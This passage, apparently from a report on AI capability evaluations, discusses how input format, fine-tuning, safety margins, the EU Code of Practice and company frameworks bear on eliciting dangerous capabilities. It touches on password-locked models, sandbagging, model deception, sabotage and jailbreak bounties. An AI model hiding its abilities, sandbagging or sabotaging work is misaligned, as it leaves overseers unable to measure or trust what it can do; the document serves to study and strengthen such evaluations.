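Fine-tuning is especially relevant to format failures. It greatly reduced the effect of separators on one Llama model and of pictures on Qwen3-VL-8B, and it unlocked many password-locked models. But it isn't a complete solution, since GPT-3.5 made illegal chess moves even after fine-tuning.

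The advantage disappears if attackers get the model's weights, because they can then fine-tune the model too. Barnett and Thiergart think that no company is close to being able to stop determined state attackers from stealing weights. They also think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to bring out what models can do.

Comparing a red team with outsiders by skill and headcount also leaves out luck and patience, which can matter more than expertise in finding the right form, as they did with dynomight's chess prompts. The red team has to find the best form before a deadline, while outsiders can keep looking for as long as the model is available. Once one of them publishes it, the others can use it.

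A developer can check whether its own testers do better than outsiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the goal of finding potential jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) better than all the participants in the company's established bug bounty programmes combined. A developer could similarly offer outsiders a reward for any input form that raises a model's score on a harmless version of a dangerous test. If they found nothing that the developer's testers had missed, the claim to have outdone attackers would be much stronger.

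The reply to the sceptics therefore works best for a securely held model whose likely attackers are amateurs using a monitored service. It is much weaker for a model with public weights or for state-backed attackers. It doesn't work for a misaligned model acting on its own because, as Barnett and Thiergart say, it is unclear how to justify the elicitation assumption in that case.

### How large a safety margin

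A developer can also allow for hidden ability by requiring scores well below the danger level. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that this margin must be large for an inability argument to work. GPT-2 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is hard to rule out that better software around AI systems will later make them dangerous. *Safety Cases* rates the argument as potentially strong if the margin is large enough. It rates the argument's prospects for future systems as weak, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute also warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's scores approach the danger level.

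Neither source gives a number for the margin, but the cases so far suggest that it would have to be very large. Naptime and repeated attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory errors twentyfold. If the danger threshold were 50%, a model would have to score below 2.5% to stay under it after a twentyfold increase. Few recent models score that low on hacking tests.

Multiplying doesn't work for a score of zero, because the result is still zero. A zero may only mean that the model can't start the task when the input is in that form, as may have been the case when Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on one ARC-AGI-3 game without a special harness. It gives little information about the margin unless the model also gets partial credit or does well on easier tasks in the same form.

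At the other extreme, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's viral-vector test was only 0.071 below the warning threshold. This test uses a different measure from multiple-choice tests, so we can't assume that a format effect would be the same size here. But with a gap this small, it would be worth running the test in a second format before relying on the result.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

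The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed public rules on elicitation among the documents discussed here. It is voluntary and offers companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for the underlying obligations and a year later for the Commission's enforcement powers.

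Companies that sign the Code agree to use at least state-of-the-art methods to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their elicitation must at least match the abilities of the attackers they are worried about, and it must also match the expected use of the model, including its harness and tools. A company that sells a model with retained reasoning could hardly meet the requirement on expected use by testing it with a harness that deletes the reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that retained its reasoning than with one that deleted it.

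The Code's rules on input form are less specific. Companies must test "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", so a model that could help someone interpret laboratory photographs should be tested with photographs. The Code doesn't expressly require testing the same task in two forms. Its examples of elicitation include thinking time, rate limits, software, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering, but not changing the encoding. A regulator could still argue that an evaluator who tried only one form hadn't minimised under-elicitation.

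Several other provisions would help expose a format failure. Evaluation teams must have the resources to inspect results and fix software bugs or refusals that lower scores. Companies must report to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's abilities. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An outside reader could spot an odd layout in any one of these samples, but five are too few to catch occasional errors reliably. If a marking program misreads 10% of replies, five samples have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one misread reply.

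The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, but does not specify its size. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Its security rules describe one class of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for a single operation. That description concerns attacks on the company's own systems, not the elicitation of a model, but if such attackers turned to a model, they would have much longer to look for a good input form than the suggested minimum gives evaluators.

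A low score can also help exempt a company from using outside evaluators. The exemption applies to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Among other things, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks. A test layout that suits the earlier model better could wrongly produce that result. The company must also know of no difference between the models that could materially raise the risk, and must leave a margin for measurement error.

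### When a company has to test again

An upper-bound claim can become false without any change to the model's weights if someone finds a better way to use the model. Redwood Research recommends treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the tests as software and training methods improve. This works only while the company controls the model, since it can't withdraw weights it has already published. Google DeepMind's paper adds that companies can't run evaluations constantly, so there will always be gaps between them.

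Under the European Commission's Code, a company must update its report and repeat the full risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Examples of such grounds include further training, new tools, more computation when the model runs, a change in how people use it, a serious incident, better evaluation methods, and other developments suggesting that the assessment was "materially inaccurate".

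A discovery like OpenAI's two settings for ARC-AGI-3 would probably qualify if it concerned a dangerous capability. If the company changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If the discovery is made elsewhere, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

Companies must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. One exception is when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) haven't changed. This exception could leave hidden abilities unreported, because a company that doesn't know about a better input form may sincerely believe that nothing has changed. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to monitor models after release. Its suggested methods include watching public forums and supporting community evaluations,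 where a discovery like dynomight's would appear.

### What companies commit to

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared what eight AI companies had reported with the Code's elicitation rules. It records practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in tests on weapons of mass destruction. Both practices give the model more chances to succeed with the input in the same form, which helps when a model fails because of bad luck or a small token budget, but not when it fails because the encoding is unsuitable.

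The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the capability thresholds at which the company adds safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI regards the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. OpenAI plans to combine frequent, cheap "Scalable Evaluations" with rarer and more rigorous "Deep Dives". If the Scalable Evaluations determine when a Deep Dive takes place, a format failure in them could delay the Deep Dive that might have revealed the failure. The framework also names areas, including sandbagging and long-range autonomy, where OpenAI is still developing its elicitation techniques.

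OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how much the burden of proof matters. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in hacking and biology, a precaution that would be justified even if the models turned out to be less capable. The card also states that none of the models reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. This claim puts an upper bound on capability, so it needs the whole chain of premises, including the one about untested forms of input.

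Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it set no numerical safety margin.

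Anthropic says in Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, and it publishes Risk Reports that it aims to have outsiders review. This flexible standard lets evaluators switch to a better input form when they find one, but it also makes the result depend more on whether reviewers think to ask which forms the company tried. For models that might sabotage important work, Anthropic expects the argument to rely heavily on the models' limited capabilities at first, and to need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

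In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that recent internal tests and expert assessments of Astra, which was then unreleased, meant the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. To act, OpenAI only had to accept that it could no longer support the claim that Astra lacked those capabilities, without having to show that Astra had them.
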